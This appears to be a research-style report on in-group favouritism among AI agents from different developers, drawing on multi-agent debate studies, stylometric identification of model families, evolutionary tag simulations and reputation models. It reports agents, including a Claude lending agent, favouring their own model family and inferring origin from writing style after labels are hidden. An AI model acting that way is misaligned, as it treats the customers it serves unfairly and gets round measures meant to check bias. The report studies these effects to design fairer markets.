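The games probably exaggerate the label's influence. They ask agents to agree on an arbitrary choice, and the label is almost the only thing that distinguishes the candidates, so a group might use it to coordinate without otherwise preferring agents from that family. An individual agent also gives up nothing by supporting its own family, and Chen found that bare labels matter much less when giving requires a sacrifice. Claude's budget decisions in the previous section showed that labels can still matter in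 that case.

The models were also mid-sized and open-weight, so the result may not hold for the most capable commercial ones. The labels were hard to miss, since the prompt showed one beside every agent's name in each round. In a real transaction, the developer's name might appear only in technical data that an agent seldom reads. Hiding it there would probably reduce favouritism less, because the cue is weaker.

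### Hiding who said what

Two other studies hid different kinds of identity and found similar effects. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The usual prompt labels each answer as the agent's own or a peer's. The researchers removed these labels and presented all the answers as opinions from agents.

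They model an agent as holding a number for each possible answer that represents how strongly it believes it. When the agent rereads its own answer or sees a peer's, it adds some weight to that answer. Its chance of choosing an answer is then that answer's share of the total. When the two disagree:

chance of switching − chance of staying = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight for peer − weight for self)] ÷ total

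Suppose an agent's belief is 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. If it adds 1 to its own answer and 3 to the peer's because of who gave them, the totals are 4 and 5, so it will probably switch to the answer it believed less. If it can't tell which answer is its own, it has no basis for weighting them differently. If it adds, say, 2 to each, the totals are 5 and 4, and it will probably keep its original answer.

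Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels made agents defer more to their peers. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. When it disagreed with a peer, it switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19%. Without the labels, it switched 51% of the time and kept its own answer 49%.

However, anonymity also reduced the rate at which right peers corrected the model's wrong answers by 15%. On the same questions, it reduced the rate at which wrong peers talked the model out of right answers by 64%, so the benefit outweighed the harm here.

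The other study, *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used human personas. It gave each agent a description of a person, then showed it conflicting answers from two peers, one with a similar description and one with a very different description. Agents more often accepted wrong answers from the similar peer. Removing the descriptions brought this favouritism close to zero. Telling the agent to judge arguments only on their logic also reduced it, more than the two other prompts tested. Such an instruction could help where hiding identities isn't practical.

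Neither study grouped agents by developer name, but both suggest that hiding identity can work when agents defer too much to others, as the debaters did, and when they trust their own kind too much, as the persona agents did.

### Every channel has to close

An agent can learn another's origin from its displayed name, its instructions, a message header or a remark in the conversation. Hiding the origin in one of these places does little if it remains visible in another, because an agent needs to see it only once.

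Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested partial and fuller hiding of model names in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. A fact-checking model sends notes to three other models, which score each statement from critical, balanced and charitable viewpoints. If their scores differ enough, each model sees the others' scores and reasoning and may revise its own score. Model names reach the scorers through both the fact-checker's notes and this exchange.

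Dietrich measured how far scorers moved towards their peers when they revised their scores, and compared runs where all names were visible to runs where some or all were hidden. A positive number in the table means scorers moved further towards their peers when they could see the names. Scores run from −2 to +2.

| Models doing the scoring | Only peers' names hidden | Fact-checker's name hidden too |
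|---|---|---|
| All Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| All GPT-5.2 | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

Hiding both the peers' names and the fact-checker's suggests that names affect single-model and mixed teams in opposite directions. Hiding the peers' names alone would have suggested that names made no difference. Dietrich explains this as two channels cancelling each other out. A simpler reading is that the peers' names had almost no effect and any influence came through the fact-checker's name.

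The evidence is weak either way, since none of the differences is statistically significant. Dietrich also ran the fully visible version twice, and for the Gemini and mixed teams the two runs differed by more than the apparent effect of hiding all the names. In the mixed team, which most resembles a market of agents from different developers, hiding names slightly increased movement towards peers. The study is more useful as a warning about test design than as a measurement of bias, because an audit that hides one channel and finds no change hasn't shown that the others are harmless.

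Agents can also use a persistent name in place of a group label. When Chen hid the group labels after ten rounds of play but left names such as "A3" visible, many models still favoured their own group. A control with fresh aliases showed that the models were recognising individuals they had dealt with before. Hiding labels after agents have already interacted may therefore not stop the favouritism. Changing agents' names regularly would prevent this recognition, but it would also erase the record of which agents had behaved well.

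### Recognising a family from its writing

An agent's writing can reveal which model produced it, even with every name removed. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained a simple statistical classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

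They then removed clues step by step. Accuracy fell to 67% when they stripped out formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and the beginnings and ends of answers. It fell to 56% when they had another model paraphrase each answer in full before stripping it in the same way. Word choice was the most informative single kind of clue, so removing the formatting leaves much of the signal.

Other classifiers have done as well or better. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that Sun and colleagues told five chat systems apart 97% of the time, and 73% of the time using only formatting marks such as headings and bullet points. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier identified the exact model only 50% of the time but the family 80% of the time, and the family is all an agent needs to know to favour a developer.

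These are trained classifiers, whereas an agent in a negotiation would usually have to recognise the style unaided. In a second study, Dietrich (2026, *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*) removed the model names from analyses of political statements and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four model families had written them. Claude was right 70.4% of the time without examples and 99.6% after seeing 40 labelled ones. Llama-3.3-70B scored no better than chance without examples and 39% with them. Some models were identifiable by their wording, such as GPT-5.2's repeated phrase "not verifiable as stated".

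A model can recognise a style without acting on it. Del Giudice and colleagues checked this by measuring how predictable each message was to each model. Models found messages from their own family slightly more predictable, whatever the labels said. But which votes they were inclined to copy depended on the labels, and without labels the groups didn't split. Similarity in style had little effect on whom they followed.

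This is reassuring about those models, but without a label they named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers. A model that knows what it is and recognises its own writing might behave differently. In the purchasing experiment in the previous section, the other agent's real model made almost no difference to Claude's decisions, which is some evidence that Claude doesn't favour its own style. But a name was always visible there, and Claude might pay more attention to style without one.

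A model could also favour a style of writing without recognising its source. Researchers disagree about why models acting as judges favour their own text. Some link it to recognising the text, and others to a preference for text that is easy for the model to predict. If the second explanation is right, hiding the origin label would not remove the preference.

### From a 25% guess to a 70% guess

Suppose four developers' models are equally common among customers' agents. If the labels are hidden and there are no other clues, a lender's agent that guesses a customer's agent runs on Claude has a 25% chance of being right. Now suppose the writing style indicates the right developer 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time.

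Out of 400 agents, 100 run on each developer's models. The style points to Claude for 70 of the 100 Claude agents and for 10 from each of the other three groups, which makes 100 agents in all. Seventy of them really are Claude, so the lender's agent is now right 70% of the time:

chance it is Claude = (0.25 × 0.7) ÷ (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.175 ÷ 0.25 = 70%

How much favouritism survives depends on how often the agent recognises its own kind and how often it mistakes outsiders for its own kind. Take the lender's agent from the first section, which runs on Claude and grants 70% of requests labelled Claude and 50% of those labelled GPT. Suppose it treats every outsider as it treats GPT, and acts on its guess exactly as it would on a label. It then grants 64% of requests from real Claude agents (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50) and 52% of requests from the rest (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50). The gap falls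 from 20 points to 12:

surviving gap = original gap × (share of own kind recognised − share of outsiders mistaken for own kind)

The table applies this formula to the studies' figures. The last row assumes that the classifier's errors fall evenly on the other seven families.

| What the lender's agent can use | Own kind recognised | Outsiders mistaken for own kind | Surviving gap |
|---|---|---|---|
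| A visible, true label | 100% | 0% | 20 points |
| The style cue in the example | 70% | 10% | 12 points |
| Claude's untrained recognition in Dietrich's test | 79% | 9% | 14 points |
| A trained classifier on paraphrased, stripped text | 56% | 6% | 10 points |

These estimates show how much favouritism could survive when labels are hidden, but the actual amount may be smaller. An agent that ignores style would show no favouritism, and an uncertain guess probably sways a decision less than a plain label does. Hiding labels would also protect some developers' agents better than others, because some are easier to recognise. In Dietrich's test, Claude identified 97% of Gemini's texts but only 44% of Mistral's.

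Dietrich suggests having another model paraphrase messages before they reach other agents. Paraphrasing weakens the cue without removing it and may change the meaning. In a loan negotiation, if a paraphrase turns "I can pay on the 5th" into "I can pay early next month", the lender loses the exact date it needs. Restricting agents to a few fixed fields, such as an amount and a date, would leave much less style to recognise, but also less room to explain unusual circumstances.

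### What happens when people can't see a marker

Attempts to reduce discrimination in hiring show that people who can't see one marker may rely on another. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Some employers, no longer able to see a record, probably used race to guess whether an applicant had one.

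An agent could do the same with origin. If a lender's agent treats GPT agents as riskier but can no longer identify them, it might instead judge customers by their payment service, country or language, if any of these is more common among GPT's users. It would then also penalise customers who share that trait but use another model.

Hiding a marker can also remove context that would have helped someone. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) studied a French programme that removed names and other personal details from job applications. Participating firms became less likely to interview minority candidates, partly because the firms that volunteered already tended to treat these candidates well, and partly because recruiters could no longer use a candidate's background to make allowances for weak points in the résumé. Something similar could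 happen to Grok agents, which rarely asked for computing time in the experiments by Cassel and colleagues. An allocator that knew this could check whether a quiet Grok agent needed a slot, but one that couldn't see the agent's origin might assume the agent needed nothing.

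## What do evolutionary models predict when group markers disappear?

Evolutionary models predict that hiding group markers will do little harm to cooperation when helpers give up little, but can destroy it when they give up a lot. The experiments in the previous section measured how agents behave soon after a label disappears, while their training stays the same. Over months, operators will drop agents that lose money and developers will retrain them, so a measure that works at first could later leave agents that help everyone open to exploitation. Researchers can study these longer-term effects by simulating evolution.

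### One cycle of the model

The best-known simulation is by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Ross Hammond, who described it in 2003. In *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006), they compared it with versions that have no tags.

The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, which is empty at the start. Its edges wrap around, so every site has exactly four neighbours. Each agent has three traits: its tag (one of four colours), whether it helps agents of its own colour, and whether it helps agents of other colours. An agent that helps nobody is called an egoist. Each cycle has four steps:

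1. **Immigration.** One agent with random traits arrives at a random empty site.
2. **Interaction.** Every agent starts the cycle with a 12% chance of reproducing, then plays a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour. Giving help lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3.
3. **Reproduction.** In random order, each agent gets one chance to reproduce. Its offspring is a copy of itself on an empty site next to it, and if there is no such site, there is no offspring. Each trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
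4. **Death.** Each agent has a 10% chance of dying, which frees its site.

The agents have no memory or reputations. A tag doesn't determine an agent's strategy, so a blue egoist can take help from blue ethnocentrics and give nothing back.

After 2,000 cycles, about 76% of agents were ethnocentric, 13% helped everyone, 9% were egoists and 2% helped only other colours. Agents still chose to help in 74% of their decisions, because 79% of meetings were between agents of the same colour. These meetings were common because offspring settle beside their parents and form single-coloured regions. When Axelrod and Hammond halved and doubled the cost of help, the number of colours, the width of the grid and the rates of mutation and immigration, at least 62% of agents were ethnocentric every time.

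### What happens without tags

In the versions without tags, an agent can only help everyone it meets or help nobody. The table shows how often agents helped.

| Setting | Without tags | With four tags |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model (help costs 1 and is worth 3) | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| Help costs 2 and is worth 3 | 14.0% | 56.1% |
| Standard costs, but half of all meetings are with random agents | 44.4% | 57.5% |
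| Standard costs, no grid, all meetings random | 4.6% | 14.5% |

Removing the tags made no measurable difference to cooperation at the standard cost of helping. When that cost was doubled, cooperation reached 56% with tags but only 14% without them. The drop from the standard model's 74% to 14% is partly due to the higher cost, so it overstates the effect of removing the tags.

A simplified calculation shows why the amount an agent loses by helping matters so much. Two regions meet at a straight border, where each agent has three neighbours from its own region and one from the other. A universal cooperator facing an egoist gains 3 − 1 = 2 points from each of its three cooperating neighbours and loses 1 point by helping the egoist, so its chance of reproducing is 12 + 6 − 1 = 17%. The egoist gets nothing from its own region and 3 points from across the border, so its chance is 12 + 3 = 15%.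 The table gives the results for three kinds of border.

| Agents facing each other | Help costs 1 | Help costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperator and egoist | 17% and 15% | 13% and 15% |
| Ethnocentric and egoist of another colour | 18% and 12% | 15% and 12% |
| Universal cooperator and ethnocentric of another colour | 17% and 21% | 13% and 18% |

Without tags, only the first kind of border exists, and cooperators win there when help costs 1 but lose when it costs 2. With tags, an ethnocentric can refuse to help an egoist of another colour, so it stays ahead at either cost. Tags don't protect an ethnocentric from egoists of its own colour, but ethnocentrics of other colours push those egoists back.

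In general, with cost c and benefit b, universal cooperators do better than the egoists across the border when:

3 × (b − c) − c > b, which simplifies to c < b/2

So without tags, cooperation should break down once the cost of helping exceeds half the benefit. The simulations roughly matched this prediction. Without tags, cooperators made up at least half the population as long as the cost was no more than 47% of the benefit. With tags, that limit rose to 78%.

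### The dispute over what tags do

Later researchers have disputed how much tags contribute to cooperation. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found more cooperation after dropping groups from the model, which seems to contradict the 14% result. But this finding is consistent with Hammond and Axelrod's figures when the cost of helping is low, where cooperation was no lower without tags. Having more groups also slightly reduced cooperation, from 78% with two colours to 72% with eight. Refusing to help other colours protects against egoists, but it also rules out useful exchanges with cooperators of those colours. If egoists are already losing, the protection adds too little to make up for the lost exchanges.

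Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, separated the effect of tags from that of family neighbourhoods. They ran the model with and without tags, and placed offspring either beside their parents or at random. Cooperation never took hold when offspring were placed at random, even with tags. When offspring stayed close, cooperation rose equally fast with and without tags for about 300 cycles. By then the grid was full and regions of cooperators were meeting regions of egoists. After that, cooperation held up with tags and declined without them, unless helpers gave up very little compared with what recipients gained. When recipients gained twice what helpers gave up, cooperation ended more than 40 percentage points higher with tags than without. When they gained four times as much, the difference was under 10 points.

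These results fit Hammond and Axelrod's. Placing offspring near their parents gets cooperation started, and tags help it survive contact with egoists when helping requires a large sacrifice. Axelrod and Hammond had already found that cooperation fell to about 5% when they placed offspring at random.

A deeper criticism is that the model may show favouritism towards relatives rather than groups. In a run that records each agent's ancestry, about three-quarters of meetings are between descendants of the same immigrant, many of them exact copies of each other. Colour is arbitrary at the start but soon becomes a good test of kinship, so that a neighbour with the same colour is a relative nearly nine times in ten. When some agents can recognise relatives directly, they displace most of the ethnocentrics. An agent that helps a neighbour is then usually helping a copy of itself, which helps back.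 *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* similarly finds that ethnocentric behaviour appears where agents are very likely to meet close relatives, and that small changes to where offspring settle affect it greatly.

This criticism convincingly explains why the model works. It narrows what the comparison at double cost shows, without overturning it. Tags sustained cooperation there because a shared colour was good evidence that the other agent would help in return, so a tag without that connection would protect nobody.

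The disagreement therefore depends mainly on three assumptions. Tags matter more when the helper gives up a large share of what the recipient gains. Cooperation requires that offspring settle near their parents or that something else brings cooperators together. Cooperation also falls as agents meet strangers more often, although tags still helped in Hammond and Axelrod's simulations when half of all meetings were random.

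### Why helping everyone loses to helping one's own

Universal cooperators and ethnocentrics treat agents of their own colour identically, so neither has an advantage early in a run. Ethnocentrics gain one when regions of different colours meet. In the calculation above, the universal cooperator at the border helps the ethnocentric and gets no help in return, so it has a 17% chance of reproducing, compared with 21% for the ethnocentric. The ethnocentric's offspring are therefore more likely to fill the next empty site.

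Another possible explanation is that ethnocentrics win because they are better at holding back egoists. Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev (2009) tested this in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?* by removing strategies from the model. Without ethnocentrics, universal cooperators beat egoists just as thoroughly as ethnocentrics did without universal cooperators. Ethnocentrics were the main obstacle to universal cooperators. But this test used the standard cost of cooperating. At double that cost, universal cooperators also lose to egoists.

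Kaznatcheev and Shultz later refined the explanation, noting that cooperators also decline on a full grid without tags, where there are no ethnocentrics to exploit them. In their view, ethnocentrics maintain their numbers with help from universal cooperators, who have no similar support when the grid is full.

The payoff table in the first section shows that agents that treat everyone alike lose out to agents that help only their own family. Agents can't favour their own family if they can't see which family others belong to. Hiding tags therefore protects universal cooperators from ethnocentrics but leaves them exposed to egoists.

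### When telling groups apart has a price

In the standard model, reading tags doesn't reduce an agent's chance of reproducing. *The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism* (Kaznatcheev, 2010) adds a penalty by lowering the starting chance of reproducing for any agent whose behaviour depends on tags. Agents that help everyone or nobody avoid the penalty because they don't need to read tags.

Universal cooperators became the fitter strategy once the charge reached 0.4 to 0.45 percentage points, less than half the 1 point an agent gives up to help another. Their numbers rose abruptly, from about 200 at charges up to 0.35 points to about 1,000 at charges of 0.7 points or more.

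Cooperation fell slightly, from about 95.5% of decisions to 91.5%. Both figures are higher than in the standard model, partly because this version had no steady flow of random immigrants. As universal cooperators replaced ethnocentrics, egoists became about five times as common, and the help they withheld outweighed the new help between groups. Four percentage points seems a modest loss for much more equal treatment, though the benefit of helping here was two and a half times the cost. Kaznatcheev did not report the effect at the costs where cooperation without tags collapses.

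This suggests that a measure can be useful without making origin undetectable. An agent can read a visible label almost effortlessly, whereas inferring a model family from its writing takes examples and computing time, and the inference may be wrong. If the inference costs more than favouritism earns, operators have no commercial reason to pay for it. That might well be the case for a small purchase, but the cost of running a classifier would be trivial relative to a large loan, so the same measure would give much less protection there.

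### From the grid to AI agents

Applying these results to AI agents means matching each element of the model to something in the agents' environment. Some matches are reasonable, but others fail in ways that change the prediction.

For AI agents, reproduction corresponds to adoption. A firm that sees a competitor's agent getting better deals may switch to the same model or copy its instructions. *Intra-generational cultural evolution and ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) describes a model that works this way, without births, deaths or a grid. Each agent has a fixed marker, which represents ethnicity, a changeable one, such as a style of dress, and a rule for which markers define its in-group. From time to time, an agent compares its earnings with another's and copies everything except the fixed marker if the other has earned more.

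Agents in this model mostly came to define their in-group by the changeable marker, which allowed cooperation across the fixed groups. In some circumstances, though, they combined the two markers and discrimination returned. AI agents could similarly come to define their in-group by membership of a payment network or trade association. Favouritism by developer would then weaken without any label being hidden, but agents would favour fellow members instead.

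Adoption differs from reproduction on the grid in that a new agent is not placed beside the one it copies. A bank in Sydney and a retailer in Oslo can adopt the same model and never deal with each other. In this respect, adoption resembles the versions with randomly placed offspring, in which cooperation never took hold.

Tags correspond to model families. A true family label could be more informative than a colour on the grid, because colour and strategy mutate separately there, while one training process shapes both an AI agent's family and much of its behaviour. The operator's instructions weaken this connection, however. In the sharing experiments described earlier, changing Claude's role description moved it from almost always sharing to almost never sharing.

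A label is also far easier to fake than a colour. On the grid, an egoist gets a new colour only through a rare mutation. An operator can put a false label on an agent in seconds, and gains most by naming whichever family is most generous to its own. Hammond and Axelrod found that agents still helped in 69% of decisions when they misjudged 10% of the time whether a neighbour shared their colour. That result doesn't extend to forgery, which favours egoists, unlike random errors. If forgery became common, a label would no longer indicate who is likely to help in return, so the protection that tags gave when the cost of helping was doubled would disappear even if every label stayed visible. Showing labels to protect cooperation therefore requires a way to verify them.

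The grid corresponds to whatever determines which agents meet. A company that runs one model throughout its operations creates something like a single-coloured region, as would a marketplace that preferred to match Claude agents with each other. In an open market, a lender's agent deals with whichever agents its customers bring. When agents from three developers shared a chat channel in the Pokémon experiment, they addressed their own developer's agents slightly less often than chance would predict. If most markets look like that, the lower rows of the table apply. When agents met at random, with no grid, they helped in under 15% of decisions even with tags, so showing origin labels in such a market would not be enough to sustain cooperation.

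In *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) studied an alternative to relying on group membership in such mixed populations. They gave agents memory and let them move around the grid. Some agents could respond only to a partner's group, and others only to what that partner had done at their last meeting. When nobody moved, 75% of agents relied on groups. Once more than 2% of agents moved in each cycle, about 80% relied on individuals, and most of those repeated whatever the partner had last done to them. Movement broke up the single-group regions, so group labels predicted behaviour less well. However, cooperation broke down when more than 10% of agents moved per cycle.

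For AI agents, this favours hiding which developer an agent comes from while giving each agent a lasting name. This works only if the same agents meet again. A customer's agent that negotiates one mortgage will probably never face the same lender's agent twice, so the lender would need to know how the customer's agent had treated others.

Mutation corresponds poorly to model updates. A mutation changes one trait of one newborn agent in a random direction, whereas a model update can change millions of agents at once in a direction the developer chose. On the grid, a new strategy has to survive as a single agent before it can spread, but a developer can give its new policy a large share of the market immediately.

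### A few firms instead of many independent agents

A simulation of many independent agents that can neither learn nor plan is also a poor guide if five developers set the default behaviour of most agents, because five firms can watch one another, respond to unequal treatment, and agree on a rule. They may also have more reason to be careful, since a developer whose agents mistreat outsiders risks retaliation against all of its customers. But this concentration also makes a bad outcome easier to reach, because one developer's decision to favour its own agents would immediately affect a large part of the market.

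Two Claude agents are closer to being copies of each other than most neighbours on the simulations' grid are, but their earnings go to different operators. If a lender's Claude agent gives a borrower's Claude agent a discount, the lender pays for it and gets nothing from the borrower's gain. The lender therefore has no interest in the borrower's success comparable to a parent's interest in its offspring. The developer might have such an interest, if agents that do well for one another attract more customers to its model. The pressure towards favouritism that the simulations describe is therefore more likely to act on developers than on the lenders and borrowers who use their models.

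Training also differs from blind selection because a developer can test for favouritism and train against it without waiting for unfair agents to fail. But the ability to choose single traits can undermine cooperation. Hales and Edmonds point out that their result depends on agents copying all of a successful competitor's traits. They think cooperation would be unlikely to emerge if agents could copy only the traits that benefit themselves. An operator can copy selectively, for example by taking a competitor's negotiating instructions and deleting the line about making concessions.

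The logic of payoffs still applies to AI agents, since it requires neither a grid nor offspring. Wherever operators keep the agents that earn more, an agent that helps everyone will lose ground to one that accepts its help and favours its own family. Hiding origin removes that advantage, but it also removes a defence against agents that never help, and this loss grows with how much an agent gives up to help. In the lending example, letting a borrower skip a payment costs the lender 1 and saves the borrower 3, the same ratio as in the standard model, where removing tags did no harm. The voting games in the previous section are an even easier case because agents gave up nothing by agreeing, and hiding labels improved results there. Hiding origin could be more harmful when helping means giving up scarce computing time during a deadline.

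Neither the percentages nor the mechanism that produced cooperation on the grid applies to AI agents in an open market. Cooperators on the grid met each other because they lived among their relatives. Market agents have no such neighbourhood, so they need another way to direct help towards those who return it. An origin label would be a poor substitute, because anyone can forge it and it describes a family rather than an individual. A record of each agent's past actions would address both problems, provided it is accurate and agents outside the family can read it.

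## How do separate reputation records produce favouritism?

If each developer keeps its own reputation records and those records contain occasional mistakes, agents will still favour their own developer's agents even when they pay no attention to origin. Training agents not to prefer their own kind may therefore not stop them from treating outsiders worse. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, the size of the difference in treatment depends mainly on the rule for judging conduct.

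### Two ways to judge an action

An agent has no direct reason to help another agent it will never meet again, but reputation can give it an indirect one. If helping earns a good reputation, and others help agents with good reputations, then helping a stranger benefits the helper later. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity because the reward comes from someone other than the agent that received the help.

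The simplest assessment rule counts helping as good and refusing as bad, so an agent that refuses to help a known cheat looks as bad as the cheat. Under this rule, Nakamura and Masuda found no favouritism, but agents helped each other only half the time, and the arrangement was unstable.

Better rules also take into account the reputation of the agent that asked for help. Simple standing and stern judging both do this, and they differ in only one case:

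| What the agent did | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Good | Good |
| Helped a bad agent | Good | **Bad** |

Stern judging is the stricter rule because it punishes anyone who helps a bad agent. It did best in the simulated competition between rules in *Stern-Judging* (2006), which attributes its success to its clarity. Under this rule, every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and a bad agent can restore its reputation with a single good move.

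Both rules belong to the "leading eight", which Ohtsuki and Iwasa found by checking every rule of this general type. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, each of the eight can maintain full cooperation and keep out free riders as long as everyone agrees on everyone else's reputation. That condition fails when agents keep separate records.

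### How one mistake spreads

In Nakamura and Masuda's model, agents belong to groups of equal size, and each group keeps one reputation record. An agent asked for help looks up the other agent in its own group's record, then helps if the entry is good and refuses if it is bad. An observer from each group then updates that group's entry for the agent that made the choice. The observers see the same action and apply the same rule, but each has a small, independent chance of entering the opposite of what it intended.

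Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each keep such a record. A single mistake could spread like this:

1. A GPT agent helps an agent in good standing. The other three records list the GPT agent as good, but Anthropic's observer lists it as bad by mistake.
2. A Claude agent meets the GPT agent, finds the bad entry and refuses to help. In Anthropic's record, the Claude agent has refused a bad agent and stays good. In the other three records, it has refused a good agent and becomes bad.
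3. Another GPT agent meets that Claude agent, finds the bad entry and refuses to help. The observers for OpenAI, Google and xAI count this as justified. Anthropic's observer counts it as the refusal of a good agent, and lists this GPT agent as bad too.

One wrong entry has led to four more, three about the Claude agent and one about the second GPT agent. Each of these four is in the record of a group the agent doesn't belong to. The agents' reputations within their own groups are unharmed, because each agent acted on the same record that its own group's observer used to judge it.

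Under simple standing, mistakes spread only through refusals like these, but under stern judging they also spread through help. If a Gemini agent helps the GPT agent from step 1, Anthropic's observer lists the Gemini agent as bad for helping an agent it already lists as bad.

### From mistakes to a lasting gap

The size of the gap depends on which agents share a record. Let μ be the chance that an observer makes a mistake, and θ the proportion of dealings between agents of the same group.

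An agent and its own group's observer always consult the same entry. The agent therefore helps those whom the observer considers good and refuses those whom the observer considers bad, which are both good actions. It gets a bad entry at home only if the observer makes a mistake:

share with a good reputation at home = 1 − μ

Another group's observer consults a different record. Under simple standing, that observer lists the agent as bad if the agent refuses someone whom the observer considers good. Let d be the share of agents that an outside record lists as bad. When mistakes are rare, d has three sources:

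- The observer makes a fresh mistake, with probability μ.
- The agent deals with a member of its own group whom its own record wrongly lists as bad, with probability θ × μ.
- The agent deals with an outsider whom its own record lists as bad, with probability (1 − θ) × d.

Adding these gives:

d = μ + θμ + (1 − θ)d, so d = μ(1 + θ)/θ

The favouritism gap is the difference between the share of good reputations at home and the share elsewhere:

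gap under simple standing = (1 − μ) − (1 − d) = μ/θ

Under stern judging, an outside observer lists an agent as bad whenever the two groups' records disagree about whoever asked for help. That agent belongs to at most one of the two groups, so at least one of the records gives an outsider's view of it. If outside records list half of all agents as good, an outsider's view is no better than a coin toss, and the two records disagree half the time. Half the agents then get bad entries, which keeps the share at one half:

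gap under stern judging = (1 − μ) − ½ = ½ − μ

Halving the mistake rate μ therefore halves the gap under simple standing, but under stern judging, fewer mistakes widen the gap very slightly in the long run because agents do better within their own group.

### Four developers and a 1% error rate

Suppose four developers have equal shares of the market, agents meet at random, and observers make mistakes 1% of the time. A quarter of dealings are then between agents of the same developer, so θ is ¼. Overall cooperation is an average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of meeting happens:

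overall cooperation = θ × (rate within groups) + (1 − θ) × (rate across groups)

| | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Help for agents of the same developer | 99% | 99% |
| Help for other agents | 95% | 50% |
| Favouritism gap | 4 points | 49 points |
| Overall cooperation | 96% | 62% |
| Stable if the benefit of help is | 1 to 1.33 times its cost | over 2.5 times its cost |

The gap under stern judging grows quickly. With four developers, each percentage point of disagreement between records becomes about 1.5 points after observers judge everyone again. If every agent starts with a good reputation everywhere, Nakamura and Masuda's equations imply that outside records list about 86% of agents as good after five rounds of judging and 56% after ten. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would delay this decline by only about six rounds.

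The last row of the table shows when agents that follow the records can hold their own. They need to earn more than agents that help everyone and agents that help nobody. With M groups, cost c and benefit b, the conditions are:

simple standing: 1 < b/c < 1/(1 − θ)

stern judging: b/c > (M − 1)(1 + θ) ÷ [1 + (M − 3)θ + Mθ²]

The formula for stern judging applies when agents meet their own group at least as often as they would by chance. For four developers, it gives 3 × 1.25 ÷ 1.5 = 2.5.

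In the lending example, where the benefit is three times the cost, stern judging is stable even though it leaves overall cooperation at 62%. Simple standing, the lenient rule, is not stable there, but the threat it faces is mild. Agents that help nobody can't spread under simple standing as long as the benefit of help exceeds its cost. Agents that help everyone without checking the record can spread, because they never earn a bad entry for a refusal that looks unjustified in another record. At the lending example's payoffs, they earn only about 0.05 more per game than the 1.92 that record-checking agents earn.

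Their arrival doesn't always end cooperation either. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) studied a similar model in which agents also fail to help by accident. With five or more separate records, simple standing led to a stable mixture of agents that check records and agents that help everyone. Under stern judging, cooperation eventually collapsed as the number of separate records grew.

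The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a real market. In the model, every group's observer sees every action, whereas a developer's record might cover only dealings that involved its own agents. In Nakamura and Masuda's simulations, agents help anyone who has no entry yet. A cautious lender's agent might refuse, which would leave outsiders worse off than in the model. On the other hand, the model allows only good and bad reputations, and a graded score would probably limit the damage from a single mistake.

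### Why one record removes the gap

If agents of all four developers read the same record, an agent and whoever judges it always consult the same entry, so everyone agrees on whether a refusal is justified. Mistakes still give 1% of agents an undeserved bad entry, but those agents lose help from insiders and outsiders alike. Everyone receives help 99% of the time under either rule, and the gap is zero. With few mistakes, cooperation is also stable at almost any benefit above the cost.

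The record must hold a single verdict on each agent. If each developer filed its own verdicts in a shared database and its agents read only those, the result would be the same as keeping four separate records. To produce a single verdict, one body could assess every agent, or the developers could pool the facts of each dealing and compute reputations from them by the same method.

Merging only some of the records achieves much less. If the four developers formed two alliances with one record each, the gap under stern judging would still be 49 points, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of groups. Overall cooperation would rise to about 75%, since half of all dealings would fall within an alliance. Kessinger and colleagues found a similar loss with a 2% error rate, where moving from one record to two cut cooperation under stern judging from 93% to 71%.

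Favouritism would also disappear if every agent kept only private notes, but cooperation would suffer. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) compared reputations shared by everyone, shared within each group, and held privately by each individual. A gap between insiders and outsiders appeared only when groups kept the records. With private reputations, agents disagree with their own group as much as with anyone else, so they have no insiders to favour, but disagreement is so common that cooperation tends to break down. A registry should therefore close the gap by raising cooperation with outsiders to the level that insiders enjoy. A gap of zero doesn't show this on its own, because the gap can also close when cooperation falls for everyone.

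### When groups judge by different rules

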